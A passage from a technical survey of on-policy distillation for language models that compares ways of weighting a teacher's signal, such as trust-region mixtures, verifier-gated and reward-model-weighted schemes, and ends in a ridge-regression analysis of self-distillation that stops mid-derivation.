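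| PW-OPSD, stronger early discount | 95.53 | 75.19 | 67.59 | 45.37 | 70.92 |

The gains are small, and the three runs repeat only the evaluation, not the training, so they don't show how much the results would vary between trained models. PW-OPSD also averages the loss differently, so that long answers no longer count for more than short ones. Only this change and the position weights together produced the full gain on AIME 2024. The same schedule raised the average by 0.35 points for a Llama-based model and 0.50 for Olmo-3-7B-Think. Jin and colleagues designed EOPD for a separate, larger teacher that has no access to the answer, so its poor result here is not a fair test of their design.

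Other evidence suggests that teachers become less reliable towards the end of an answer. Liu, Lou and colleagues found that the teacher's accuracy and confidence fall as the student's text gets longer, and that training on answers of up to 39,000 tokens gave worse results than training on answers of up to 16,000. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) describes an extreme case in which both models spread their probabilities over almost the whole vocabulary late in the answer, and the useful signal came from earlier positions.

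The results probably differ because the experiments measured different things. The PW-OPSD test used only solutions that reached the right result. Late in such a solution, the student has already done most of the reasoning, so changing one token rarely makes the result wrong. The test may therefore measure how far the solution has progressed more than how good the teacher is. The PW-OPSD teacher also knew the answer, while the teacher in *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* had to work it out from text that might contain errors. With a teacher that doesn't know the answer, a schedule that gives early tokens less weight could give the most weight to the worst signals.

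### A verifier's verdict on the whole answer

A verifier is a program that checks whether an answer is correct, for example by comparing a final number or running code against tests. RG-OPD combines its verdict with the probabilities that the two models give the student's answer. Let L_T be the sum of the log-probabilities that the teacher gives the answer's tokens, and L_S the same sum for the student. Let R be the answer's reward compared with the average for the student's other answers to the same question. The scheme keeps the teacher's signal for the answer if

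- R > 0 and L_T > L_S, or
- R ≤ 0 and L_T < L_S.

Otherwise, the scheme drops the teacher's signal, so w is 0 or 1 for the whole answer. Suppose L_S is −50 and L_T is −60. If the answer is correct and others were wrong, learning from the teacher would probably make the student less likely to give it, so the scheme drops the signal. If the answer is wrong, the teacher would push the student away from it, so the scheme keeps the signal.

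Akhondzadeh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with the 14B version as its teacher and tested it on six benchmarks of mathematics, coding and instruction following. The table shows average scores.

| Longest answer allowed | Student before training | Reverse KL on all answers | RG-OPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 tokens | 42.7 | 44.0 | 46.9 |
| About 8,000 tokens | 45.6 | 50.9 | 53.7 |

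The filter removed only about 10% of tokens early in training and 30% at the end. It reduced the harm to instruction following but did not prevent it. With the shorter limit, the instruction-following score fell from 52.1 to 46.3 under plain reverse KL and to 48.6 under RG-OPD.

The rule has two weaknesses. First, because the student wrote the answers, it gives them a higher log-probability on average than the teacher does, so the filter tends to keep wrong answers and drop correct ones. Part of the gain may therefore come from leaving correct answers alone. Second, the rule fails when all the student's answers to a question are correct. Every R is then 0, which the formula treats like a wrong answer, so it keeps the signal where the teacher would make correct answers less likely, one of the failures the scheme is meant to prevent.

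*SCOPE* treats the student's correct and wrong answers differently. The student learns from its correct answers without the teacher, and from its wrong answers with the teacher, each weighted in inverse proportion to the teacher's perplexity. If two wrong answers have perplexities of 2 and 4, the first gets two thirds of their combined weight. *SCOPE* averaged 55.2% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 52.3% for ordinary on-policy distillation, though some of this gain may come from the extra training on correct answers.

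*SCOPE* and RG-OPD can treat the same wrong answer in opposite ways. If the teacher gives the answer a higher probability than the student does, RG-OPD drops it because the teacher would reinforce the mistake. *SCOPE* may give it a large weight because the teacher seems familiar with the text. The recovery experiment supports *SCOPE* by suggesting that the teacher could still finish such an answer correctly, but it doesn't show that the teacher's probabilities for the student's own tokens would discourage the error.

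Neither scheme checks whether the teacher can solve the problem. *Verify Before You Distill* (2026) has the teacher answer each question too, checks its answers with the same verifier, and uses the result to choose between the teacher's signal and the verifier's signal alone.

### Comparing next steps with a process reward model

A verdict on the whole answer can't show where the answer went wrong. Saadi and Wang therefore use a process reward model, which a developer trains to score the individual steps of a solution. At each position, the teacher and the student each propose a next token, and the process reward model gives each proposal a score between 0 and 1. The loss at that position is then multiplied by

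ratio = student's score / teacher's score

With Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the teacher and the 1.5B model as the student, the student's proposal scored at least as high as the teacher's at 28.8% of positions. In one example, a partial solution calculating the cost of printing 7 copies of 25 pages at $0.10 a page ends at "$17". The teacher continues with "550" and the student with ".50", which gives the correct amount, $17.50. The student's continuation scored 0.589, about 7 times the teacher's 0.085.

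Because the ratio multiplies the teacher's loss, the student here moves towards the teacher's probabilities with about seven times the normal strength. In terms of the mixed target, w would be about −6, the opposite of partial trust. The teacher's full distribution may still give ".50" some probability, but the formula doesn't ensure that the larger step favours it.

Saadi and Wang explain the choice in terms of difficulty. They expect the student to learn more from situations it can handle, where its proposal scores well, than from those where it is far behind. They tested their choice against the inverse ratio, which would reduce the teacher's weight to about a seventh in the printing example.

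| Weight on the teacher's loss | Mathematics, average of seven benchmarks | Code, average of four |
|---|---|---|
| Equal everywhere | 57.87 | 64.67 |
| Teacher's score / student's score | 56.20 | 65.33 |
| Student's score / teacher's score (VCRD) | 59.96 | 67.72 |
| VCRD, rescaled to an average weight of 1 | 58.70 | 68.05 |

The mathematics results depend on a few problems. On AMC23, accuracy rose from 47.5% with equal weights to 60.0% with VCRD. Scores on that benchmark move in steps of 2.5 points, which implies 40 problems and a difference of five. Those five problems account for 1.8 of the 2.1 points in the average gain. Most of the inverse ratio's loss comes from AIME 2024, where accuracy fell from 13.3% to 3.3%, or three problems out of 30.

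The code results support the scheme more strongly. The gain remained after rescaling, so a larger overall loss doesn't explain it. But the inverse ratio also beat equal weights on code, by 0.66 points, so some of the benefit may come from varying the weights in either direction. When Saadi and Wang corrupted the ordering of the teacher's and student's scores, performance fell gradually, which suggests the scores carry useful information.

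The process reward model can make mistakes, and here it scores single tokens, which may be only fragments of a step. VCRD is also only partly on-policy. Both models generate their texts once, before training, so as the student learns, its texts become less and less like what it would currently generate.

### Weighting among several teachers

A developer may have separate teachers for different skills. *Distill What You Trust* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents TrustMOPD, which divides the weight among teachers that began as the same model. Teacher k's share at a token is proportional to (ρ_k/μ_k)^γ, where ρ_k measures how far its log-probabilities have moved from the original model's and μ_k is its average movement. With specialists in mathematics, code and instruction following, TrustMOPD closed 91.5% of the gap between the untrained student and the best teacher for each task, and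 98.0% when many questions needed two skills. The best alternatives without subject labels closed 54.4% and 54.5%, respectively. The teachers' shares always add up to 1, so the student's own prediction never receives any weight.

### How much of the gain needs a teacher

Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, argue that much of a student's improvement comes from making unlikely tokens rarer. Schemes that weight the teacher's signal assume instead that students improve by learning what the teacher knows. When a student samples tokens, it sometimes picks an unlikely one, which can send the answer in a bad direction. The teacher usually gives such tokens even less probability, so training makes them rarer. But the student's own probabilities already show which tokens are unlikely, so a developer could penalise them without a teacher.

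Ding and Zhang first measured how often the teacher's signal was wrong. For each of 500 mathematics questions, they took one correct and one incorrect answer from Qwen3-1.7B and looked at the tokens of the final result. They counted a signal as noisy if it lowered the probability of a correct result or raised the probability of an incorrect one. The noise rate was 30.6% with a 4B teacher, 34.7% with a 30B teacher and 50.6% with a 235B teacher. The largest teacher's signal was negative for about 97% of results, whether correct or incorrect.

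They then trained one student on all answers, one only on answers with noisy signals, and one only on answers without them. All three reached similar accuracy after a similar number of steps.

These two findings are weaker evidence against the teacher than they seem. The measure uses only the sign of the advantage, so if the student gives a correct result a probability of 0.9999 and the teacher gives it 0.999, the signal counts as noisy even though the two models nearly agree. The final result is also a tiny part of an answer, and the teacher's signals on the rest may have been good in all three groups.

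Ding and Zhang's experiment without a teacher is harder to dismiss. They first used the teacher's advantages to train the student on only the 20% of tokens in each answer to which it had given the lowest probabilities. This worked about as well as training on all tokens. They then removed the teacher's influence by replacing every advantage with −0.5, and the student still did about as well. But when they used a fixed advantage of +0.2, the answers shrank to almost nothing within 40 steps.

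A fixed penalty works because it is applied only to unlikely tokens. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the student picks the last. An advantage of −0.5 pushes its logit down in proportion to 0.45 and pushes the other two up in proportion to 0.30 and 0.15. If all tokens were penalised equally, these effects would cancel out over many random choices, because the student also picks the likely tokens. Penalising only the unlikely ones shifts probability towards what the student already prefers. This reinforces the student's own prediction, as versions (b) and (c) of the mixed target do.

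The researchers developed this into a method called OPSA, whose penalty grows from 0.5 to 1 as the student's entropy increases. The table shows percentage accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3's "thinking mode", in which the model reasons at length before answering, was off in every row except the last.

| Training | AIME 2024 | Average of three competitions | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.44 | 9.62 | 4,457 |
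| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 33.96 | 24.79 | 19,108 |
| On-policy distillation, 4B teacher | 32.08 | 22.15 | 15,286 |
| OPSA, no teacher | 48.85 | 35.83 | 23,205 |
| None, thinking mode on | 46.56 | 35.24 | – |

The last row suggests that the training largely restored an ability the researchers had turned off, since turning on thinking mode improved the untrained model about as much as OPSA did. A student in this position can improve a lot without learning anything new, which makes the teacher look less useful than it might be in other settings. But OPSA also helped with thinking mode on, raising the three-competition average from 35.24% to 40.71%. It also improved Olmo3-7B-Think, which always reasons at length, by about 5 points on each competition. Ding and Zhang tested no model larger than 9B.

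The usual loss can fail to pass on some of the teacher's knowledge. Ding and Zhang found that tokens to which the student gives high probability contribute almost nothing to training. Cao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Bernoulli On-Policy Distillation*, attribute this to the loss itself. The update to a chosen token's logit is proportional to A(1 − p), where p is the student's probability for the token and A is the log of the ratio of the teacher's probability to p. If the student gives the token 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.70, the update is only about −0.0035, despite the large disagreement. Their method matches the two probabilities directly, which restored much of the signal for such tokens and improved results.

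A single update can even move the student away from the teacher. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (2026) shows that the change in a token's probability depends on which token the student picked and on the student's distribution. In the three-token example, penalizing the last token mostly raises the probability of the first, even if the teacher would give the first a probability below 0.6.

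The results for TrustMOPD are the clearest evidence that teachers pass on knowledge. Sun and colleagues also trained students on the same mixture of questions with just one specialist each as the teacher. On code, the student's score rose from 15.97 to 20.77 with the code specialist but was 15.60 with the instruction specialist. On following instructions, it rose from 41.66 to 48.33 with the instruction specialist but only to 42.17 with the code specialist. If training only suppressed unlikely tokens, the choice of teacher would matter much less.

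A teacher's knowledge may be hard to pass on one token at a time. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports an experiment that replaced part of a student's answer with the teacher's text and let the student continue. One teacher token raised the success rate by 1.40 points, from 9.91% to 11.31%. The gain was 3.25 points with 16 tokens, 16.51 with 128, and 79.68 when the teacher wrote the rest of the answer.

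Ding and Zhang's result means that a gain over equal weights is not enough to show that trust weights found the teacher's reliable tokens. The weights may only have changed how strongly training suppresses unlikely tokens, or how long the answers become. *DIAL-OPD* (2026) illustrates the problem. A token's advantage is the same whether the student and teacher give it probabilities of 0.08 and 0.8 or 0.0001 and 0.001. When training used only the tokens with the highest advantages, replacing those to which both models gave at most 1% raised scores by 6.4 to 12.8 points. The choice of tokens can therefore matter a great deal, but the gain also fits Ding and Zhang's account, because training would otherwise have made these unlikely tokens more common.

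Their experiment used the loss that scores only the token the student picked. EOPD's main term also does this, but RG-OPD compares the 50 most likely tokens, and PW-OPSD and VCRD compare full distributions, so the result may not apply to those three. A direct test of any of these schemes would compare it with a baseline that has no teacher and applies a fixed penalty to the student's unlikely tokens, trained until its answers are as long as the scheme's. Only a gain over that baseline would be evidence that the teacher's signal and the weights placed on it contributed.

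## Targets between the student and the teacher

Several methods from 2026 limit how far the teacher can move the student's predictions at each token. They train the student toward a distribution partway between its own and the teacher's, using the distance between the two models as the reliability signal.

### The closest distribution within a budget

Early in training, a student's own text can be so poor that the teacher has little useful to add. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Region Behavior Blending for On-Policy Distillation*, show a student that was given a problem about number bases and wandered off into daily life under COVID-19. Their method, TRB, lets the teacher help write the text at this stage. It draws each token from a distribution μ that is as close as possible to the teacher's q without leaving a fixed KL divergence ε, the budget, around the student's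 p:

minimise KL(μ‖q), subject to KL(μ‖p) ≤ ε

To solve this, attach a multiplier η ≥ 0 to the constraint and set the derivative with respect to each token's probability to zero. This gives

(1 + η) log μ = log q + η log p + constant

Dividing by 1 + η and writing b for 1/(1 + η), the solution is

μ ∝ p^(1−b) · q^b

This is a geometric mixture, a weighted average of log-probabilities rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The student's share, 1 − b, serves as the trust weight w. The derivative of KL(μ‖p) with respect to b is b times the variance of log(q/p) under μ, which is never negative. Increasing b therefore never brings μ closer to the student, so TRB can use a binary search at every token to find the largest b that the budget allows. If the teacher is within the budget, b is 1.

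Suppose the student gives A a probability of 0.2, the teacher gives it 0.9, and b is 0.5. The geometric mixture is proportional to √(0.2 × 0.9) ≈ 0.42 for A and √(0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.28 for B, which normalize to 0.6 and 0.4. The mixture's KL divergence from the student is 0.6 log(0.6/0.2) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.8) ≈ 0.38. A linear mixture with equal shares, the kind used in most earlier schemes, gives A a probability of 0.55.

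| Teacher's probability of A | Linear mixture, equal shares | Geometric mixture, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.94 |

The geometric mixture responds far more than the linear one to a very confident teacher, because the step from 0.9 to 0.999 is small in probability but large in log-odds. For the same reason, a very low probability from either model can nearly eliminate a token from the geometric mixture. If the student gives a token 0.5 and the teacher gives it one in a million, the linear mixture still gives it about 0.25, while the geometric mixture gives it about 0.001. *AMiD* (2025), which places both mixtures in one family, states that in the limiting case the linear mixture keeps every token with nonzero probability under either model, while the geometric mixture keeps only those with nonzero probability under both.

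TRB's budget removes most of this sensitivity to confidence. With two answers and a budget of 0.38, A's probability in the target is 0.6 for either teacher, because b falls from 0.5 to 0.22 when the teacher's probability rises to 0.999. The experiments used much smaller budgets, from 0.001 to 0.05. At a budget of 0.02, A's probability rises only from 0.2 to 0.28.

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) derive the same formula for a different pair of distributions. They mix a teacher that changes during training with its initial version to keep the teacher from drifting.

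### Blending the text or the target

TRB changes only the distribution that produces the text. The loss at each position is still the ordinary reverse KL between student and teacher, so the teacher's predictions carry as much weight as before. The budget shrinks to zero over the first 15 to 50 steps, after which the student generates all the text.

Plyusov and colleagues trained two students on mathematics. Qwen3-1.7B-Base, with Qwen3-8B as its teacher, averaged 33.2% on five benchmarks with TRB and 32.3% with ordinary on-policy distillation. Qwen3-0.6B-Base, with Qwen3-4B as its teacher, averaged 44.4% on four benchmarks with TRB and 44.0% with ordinary distillation. When the budget was kept constant throughout training, the students' averages fell to 32.6% and 43.8%, so the teacher's help seems to be useful mainly at the start.

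These gains are small, and the way the researchers selected results favoured TRB. They tried 15 combinations of budget and warm-up length, tested each run every 20 steps, and reported the best checkpoint on the same benchmarks they used for the comparison. They tried only one configuration of ordinary distillation. The larger student also reached 32.8% with no help from the teacher when its sampling was made less random during warm-up.

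*SAKI* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) retested TRB with a fixed schedule, a different 4B teacher and seven benchmarks, and found smaller gains. TRB scored 27.9% against 27.3% for the 1.7B student and 17.2% against 17.1% for the 0.6B student. The share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts fell slightly for the larger student, from 45.0% to 44.6%, and rose from 31.6% to 33.6% for the smaller one. During warm-up, TRB also requires keeping both models in memory and running the teacher token by token as the text grows.

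Other methods apply a geometric mixture to the training target and leave the text to the student. The target in Veto, from Jang, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Stable On-Policy Distillation through Adaptive Target Reformulation*, is

target ∝ q · p^β

The exponents sum to more than 1, so this target may not lie between the two models' predictions. If both models give A a probability of 0.9 and β is 0.5, the target is 0.96. A constant β would make the student more certain than its teacher, but β falls to zero during training, so the final target is the teacher's distribution.

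Compared with ordinary on-policy distillation, Veto raised accuracy on GSM8K from 35.1% to 39.9% and the share of HumanEval programming problems solved on the first attempt from 22.9% to 29.0%. When Plyusov and colleagues ran Veto in their own two settings, it gained 0.3 points in one and lost 0.3 in the other.

Jang and colleagues attribute the benefit partly to avoiding exploding gradients. Under the usual KL divergence, the ratio q/p of the teacher's probability to the student's grows without limit when the student gives almost no probability to a token that the teacher rates as likely. The gradient with respect to p does grow this way, but the gradient with respect to the logits is p − q, which never exceeds 1 in size. The argument is much stronger for the sampled form of reverse KL, where the training signal itself can grow without limit.

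### A proximal teacher

The signal log(q/p) approaches minus infinity as q, the teacher's probability for the picked token, approaches zero, so a few tokens with very low q can outweigh everything else in a batch.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Policy Distillation*, address this with a method called TOP-D. They replace the teacher with a "proximal teacher", the linear mixture αq + (1 − α)p, where α is 0.1 or 0.2. The student's share w is therefore 0.9 or 0.8. The signal becomes

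log[(αq + (1 − α)p) / p] = log(α·q/p + 1 − α)

The mixture keeps at least 1 − α of the student's probability however small q is, so the signal cannot fall below log(1 − α), which is −0.105 for α = 0.1. The signal from a geometric mixture is α·log(q/p), which has no lower bound.

| Student's probability for the token it picked | Teacher's probability | Ordinary signal | Linear mixture, α = 0.1 | Geometric mixture, α = 0.1 |
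|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.50 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | −2.08 | −0.09 | −0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | −6.68 | −0.105 | −0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.000000001 | −20.50 | −0.105 | −2.05 |

In TOP-D, a geometric mixture would change nothing, because it would multiply the signals by a constant factor α that cancels when the method divides them by their standard deviation. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) uses linear mixing for image generators for a similar reason. A linear mixture rescales the correction separately for each sample, whereas a geometric mixture rescales every correction equally.

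Linear mixing also changes the direction of training. When α·q/p is small, the signal is close to α(q/p − 1). Averaged over the tokens the student might pick, this moves each logit in proportion to α(q − p), which is the update for forward KL, KL(q‖p). Besides capping reverse KL, TOP-D therefore behaves much like forward KL when α is small.

The main experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 as the teacher. The table shows percentage accuracy on six benchmarks: AMC 2023, MATH-500, Olympiad problems and three years of AIME.

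| Training | 8B student, AIME 2024 | 8B student, average of six | 1.7B student, AIME 2024 | 1.7B student, average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.4 | 32.0 | 3.4 | 19.2 |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier (DAPO) | 32.9 | 47.4 | 12.3 | 26.4 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 24.6 | 49.6 | 9.0 | 29.2 |
| TOP-D | 50.4 | 62.1 | 20.3 | 37.8 |

These are by far the largest gains of any method in this group, but TOP-D also updates the student more often. It divides each batch into 16 parts and updates the student after each one, while ordinary distillation makes one update per batch at the same learning rate. Training lasted only about 200 to 400 steps, so the student trained with ordinary distillation may have learned less by then.

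Xie and colleagues tested the 1.7B student without the proximal teacher, and then without the repeated updates. With 16 updates per batch but no proximal teacher, training became unstable and accuracy fell. With the proximal teacher but only one update per batch, the student improved much more slowly. The proximal teacher seems to keep training stable during repeated updates, which probably account for much of the speed. Clipping the signal at a fixed minimum would also bound it, but the published comparison does not include this simpler method.

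### Training only where the teacher is reliable

TrOPD, from Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, sorts the student's tokens into trusted ones and outliers. It trusts a token at random with probability

min(q/p, 1)

The rule comes from speculative decoding, which speeds up text generation by having a large model accept or reject tokens proposed by a small one. Suppose the student gives token A a probability of 0.2 and token B 0.8, while the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. If the student picks A, TrOPD always trusts it. If the student picks B, TrOPD trusts it one time in eight. In this example, TrOPD trusts 30% of the student's picks on average, and the share rises to 100% as the two models converge.

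Trusted tokens get the ordinary signal log(q/p). This bounds the average penalty, because the signal times the probability of using it, (q/p)·log(q/p), cannot go below −0.37. A trusted token can still get a very large penalty, but this is rare.

At outliers, TrOPD switches to the usual KL divergence over the teacher's 64 most likely tokens. The teacher still has full influence there, so w is 0 in the mixed target. The switch guards more against errors in the one-token estimate of the loss than against errors by the teacher. Xing and colleagues write that the extra term vanishes when the student gives the teacher's likely tokens almost no probability, but in that case KL(q‖p) grows without limit and its gradient with respect to the logits stays large.

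The method also starts some answers with text written by the teacher, which the student imitates and then continues. The length of these openings shrinks to zero during training.

The researchers tested three student-teacher pairs. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B learned from a mathematics teacher, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, and, in a separate run, from the more general Skywork-OR1-7B. Qwen3-SFT-1.7B learned from Qwen3-Nemotron-4B. The table shows average scores on five mathematics, code and science benchmarks for the DeepSeek student, and on seven benchmarks, including instruction following, for the Qwen3 student.

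| Training | DeepSeek 1.5B, mathematics teacher | DeepSeek 1.5B, general teacher | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.7 | 34.7 | 39.9 |
| Ordinary on-policy distillation | 37.1 | 33.0 | 48.3 |
| Signal clipped at a fixed limit | 38.8 | 35.6 | 48.6 |
| TrOPD | 40.6 | 37.6 | 51.7 |
| Teacher | 58.5 | 58.8 | 73.4 |

With the general teacher, ordinary distillation made the student worse than it was before training, while TrOPD improved it. All the methods used the same number of steps and learning rate, which makes this comparison fairer than TOP-D's.

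On three mathematics benchmarks, ordinary distillation averaged 46.8%. Dropping the outliers raised the average to 47.7%, while clipping them instead gave 47.9% and switching them to the other divergence gave 49.0%. Then adding the teacher's openings brought it to 49.9%. About a third of the gain therefore comes from suppressing extreme signals, and the rest from teaching the student in other ways. The dropping and clipping runs used a fixed threshold, so they don't show whether the random rule is better at finding unreliable tokens.

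### Distance and correctness

The distance between two models measures how much they disagree, but not which of them is right. Suppose A is the correct answer, and a scheme limits the training target to a KL divergence of 0.1 from the student. If the student gives A a probability of 0.05 and the teacher gives it 0.95, the target is only 0.17, although the teacher is right. If the student gives A 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.2, the target is the teacher's 0.2, because the teacher is within the limit even though it is wrong.

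Researchers have also read the same disagreement in opposite ways. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *DemoPSD*, study self-distillation in which the teacher has seen the correct answer. If its prediction differs greatly from the student's, they assume that it is relying on the answer rather than on reasoning the student could learn. Their target is a geometric mixture whose trust weight grows with disagreement:

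w = w_max · (2σ(c·d) − 1)

Here d is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of the distance between the two distributions, c sets the sensitivity, and w_max caps w so that the teacher keeps some influence. When the loss is reverse KL, mixing p into the target multiplies the teacher's signal by 1 − w. On science questions, the method beat self-distillation without the mixture by up to 4.2% in accuracy over 16 attempts.

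*SAKI* uses TRB's blended distribution to write the text, but has the student propose each token first and replaces the proposal only when the blend requires it. Training is unchanged except where a token is replaced, and there the student trains directly on the teacher's most likely token. Wei and colleagues argue that the student learns too little from reverse KL at these points, because reverse KL gives little weight to tokens the student rarely picks.

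This raised the averages from TRB's 27.9% and 17.2% to 29.0% and 18.4%. For the larger student, the same number of direct updates at random positions gave 28.3%, so with this teacher, more than half of that student's gain came from placing the updates where the models disagreed.

The two findings need not conflict, since a teacher that has seen the answer can disagree with the student for a reason that a separate teacher cannot. But they mean that the same distance between student and teacher can have different interpretations. *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026) measured how well the teacher's signal at each token pointed towards success. The signal was slightly better where the models disagreed, but the paper calls high divergence "necessary but not sufficient" because the signal still pointed the wrong way at many high-divergence tokens. The correlations were tiny, about 0.04 or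 less for Jensen-Shannon divergence, and the pattern was weaker for the larger of two students.

Moving closer to the teacher does not guarantee improvement. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) restricted training to problems the student could not solve, so most of the training text already contained an error. Distillation reduced the student's KL divergence from the teacher but did not improve its accuracy.

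One defense of these methods is that they are meant to keep training stable. A limit on each step can prevent a few extreme signals from ruining the run, even if it doesn't identify the teacher's mistakes. TOP-D supports this, since training is unstable without its proximal teacher. The limit can also relax as the student improves. Veto removes it on a schedule, TOP-D rebuilds its target around the current student in every round, and TrOPD counts more tokens as trusted as the models converge. *Learning What to Imitate* (2026) varies the mixing weight by token with the student's state, whereas earlier methods fixed the teacher's share at 0.1 for stability.

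The reply is convincing about stability, but accepting it means giving up the claim that the limit protects the student from a wrong teacher. Xie and colleagues prove that if the student matches each new target exactly, its distance from the teacher is multiplied by 1 − α each round. With α = 0.1, only a tenth of the original distance remains after 22 rounds, whether the teacher is right or wrong. Given enough training, the student also gets close to a correct teacher that starts far away, though the limit delays this.

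The distance between student and teacher may still help in choosing a teacher. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* found that a large gap between the models can turn the teacher's signal into noise, and that the best teacher was neither the strongest nor the easiest to imitate. Success depended on whether the teacher's token-level signals distinguished the student's correct answers from its incorrect ones. Measuring this requires answers that have been checked for correctness, so the distance between the models is not enough.

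## Self-distillation and label smoothing as forms of the same mixture

Self-distillation and label smoothing apply the mixed target without a separate teacher. In self-distillation, a model trains on the given labels, and a new copy of it then trains on a mixture of those labels and the first copy's predictions:

target(x) = (1 − ξ)·given label + ξ·earlier prediction

Self-distillation papers call the first copy of the model the teacher because it supplies soft labels. In terms of trust, though, the given labels act as the teacher, since they come from outside and may be wrong, while the earlier prediction is the model's own. The mixing weight ξ therefore corresponds to the trust weight w. Label smoothing uses the same formula with a uniform distribution in place of the earlier prediction.

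The earlier prediction stays frozen while the new copy trains, unlike the refreshed prediction in version (a) of the mixed target, so even a constant ξ can change the result. A constant ξ has this effect only if the first copy did not reproduce its labels exactly. The mismatch is usually due to regularization, which limits how closely a model fits its data.

### The best weight in one dimension

Ridge regression, a simple method with an adjustable restraint, makes it possible to calculate the best ξ. It fits a linear formula to the data and adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients, which shrinks the coefficients towards zero. Suppose there is only one coefficient, and let z be the value that would fit the labels best without a penalty. Because the labels contain errors, z equals the true coefficient plus some noise. Ridge regression gives the coefficient

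s·z, where s = S/(S + λ)

and S is the sum of the squared inputs. The multiplier s lies between 0 and 1.

The refit uses the mixed labels. Without a penalty, the coefficient that fits them best is (1 − ξ)z + ξsz, and the penalty multiplies this by s again. The new coefficient is therefore

s[1 − ξ(1 − s)]·z

To find the best ξ, consider any multiplier m. Its average squared error is (1 − m)²·signal² + m²·noise variance, where the signal is the true coefficient. The first term grows as m shrinks the signal, and the second grows as m lets in more noise. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best multiplier:

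c = signal²/(signal² + noise variance)

Self-distillation reaches this multiplier when s[1 − ξ(1 − s)] = c, which means

ξ = (1 − c/s)/(1 − s)

The table shows the results for a signal of 1 and s = 0.8.

| Noise variance | Best multiplier c | Best ξ | Error of the first fit | Error at ξ = 1 | Error at the best ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | −0.68 | 0.104 | 0.171 | 0.091 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.200 | 0.232 | 0.200 |
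| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.360 | 0.334 | 0.333 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.88 | 0.680 | 0.539 | 0.500 |

The best weight ξ lies between 0 and 1 only when the noise variance is between 0.25 and about 0.56. With more noise than that, ξ exceeds 1 and the given labels get a negative weight. This helps because the first fit keeps 80% of the noise in z, and training on its predictions alone still leaves 64%. Subtracting part of the labels removes more. If z is 1, for example, the mixed labels at ξ = 1.875 correspond to a coefficient of 1.875 × 0.8 − 0.875 × 1 = 0.625, which the penalty shrinks to 0.5. The signal shrinks by the same factor, but with this much noise, the reduction in noise outweighs the loss of signal.

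When there is little noise, the first fit shrinks the coefficient too much. A negative ξ exaggerates the difference between the labels and the predictions, which compensates for the shrinking in the refit. For a noise variance of 0.1 and z = 1, the mixed labels correspond to a coefficient of 1.14, which the refit shrinks to 0.91.

In one dimension, self-distillation is an indirect way of changing the penalty. A single fit with s = c gives exactly the same coefficient as the best refit. At a noise variance of 1, that means raising λ from S/4 to S.

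### Why several dimensions differ

With many features, the data have several independent directions. Ridge regression multiplies the coefficient in direction j by sⱼ = Sⱼ/(Sⱼ + λ), which shrinks it more in directions where the data vary less. If the signal is equally strong in every direction, the best multipliers follow this formula, with λ equal to the variance of the label errors divided by the squared signal. The same penalty is then best in every direction, so self-distillation cannot improve on it.

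When the signal is uneven across directions, no single ridge penalty λ gives every direction its ideal multiplier. Suppose there are two directions, with S₁ = 1 and S₂ = 0.25, and the signal is 1 in the first and 0 in the second. If the label errors have a variance of 1, the noise variances of the two unpenalised coefficients are 1 and 4, and the ideal multipliers are 0.5 and 0. The best ridge penalty, about 1.7, gives multipliers of 0.37 and 0.13 and a total error of 0.60. Self-distillation with λ = 0.22 and ξ = 2.1 gives the ideal multipliers and an error of 0.50, because adjusting ξ as well as λ makes it possible to suppress the direction that contains only noise without shrinking the other too far.

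Das and Sanghavi (2023), in *Understanding Self-Distillation in the Presence of Label Noise*, proved that self-distillation with the best ξ beats the best-tuned ridge penalty under a general condition, which holds, for example, when the signal is strongest in the directions where the data vary most. They also proved that self-distillation brings no improvement in some cases. In their analysis, the best ξ always rises with label noise and exceeds 1 when the noise is high enough.

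### Conditions for strict improvement

These results assume that the labels follow a linear formula plus random errors. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, dropped that assumption. They start from the fact that the refit's predictions lie on a straight line between those of the first fit (ξ = 0) and those of a fit to the predictions alone (ξ = 1). The mean squared error on new data is therefore a quadratic function of ξ, with its minimum at

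ξ* = (R − C)/D

The lowest error is R − (R − C)²/D, where R is the first fit's mean squared error, C is the average product of the two fits' errors, and D is the average squared difference between their predictions.

Dang and colleagues then show that R − C = −(λ/2)·R′(λ), where R′(λ) is the rate at which the first fit's error changes with the penalty. This has two consequences:

- Unless R′(λ) is zero, the refit with the best weight is strictly better than the first fit.
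- The best weight is positive if a larger penalty would have reduced the first fit's error, and negative if a smaller one would have.

The result holds for any training data on which the two fits differ, even when the new data come from a different source. But it compares the refit with a first fit at the same λ, so part of the improvement may come only from correcting a badly chosen penalty.

To beat the best penalty λ*, it is enough that

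D(λ*) < (λ*²/2)·R″(λ*)

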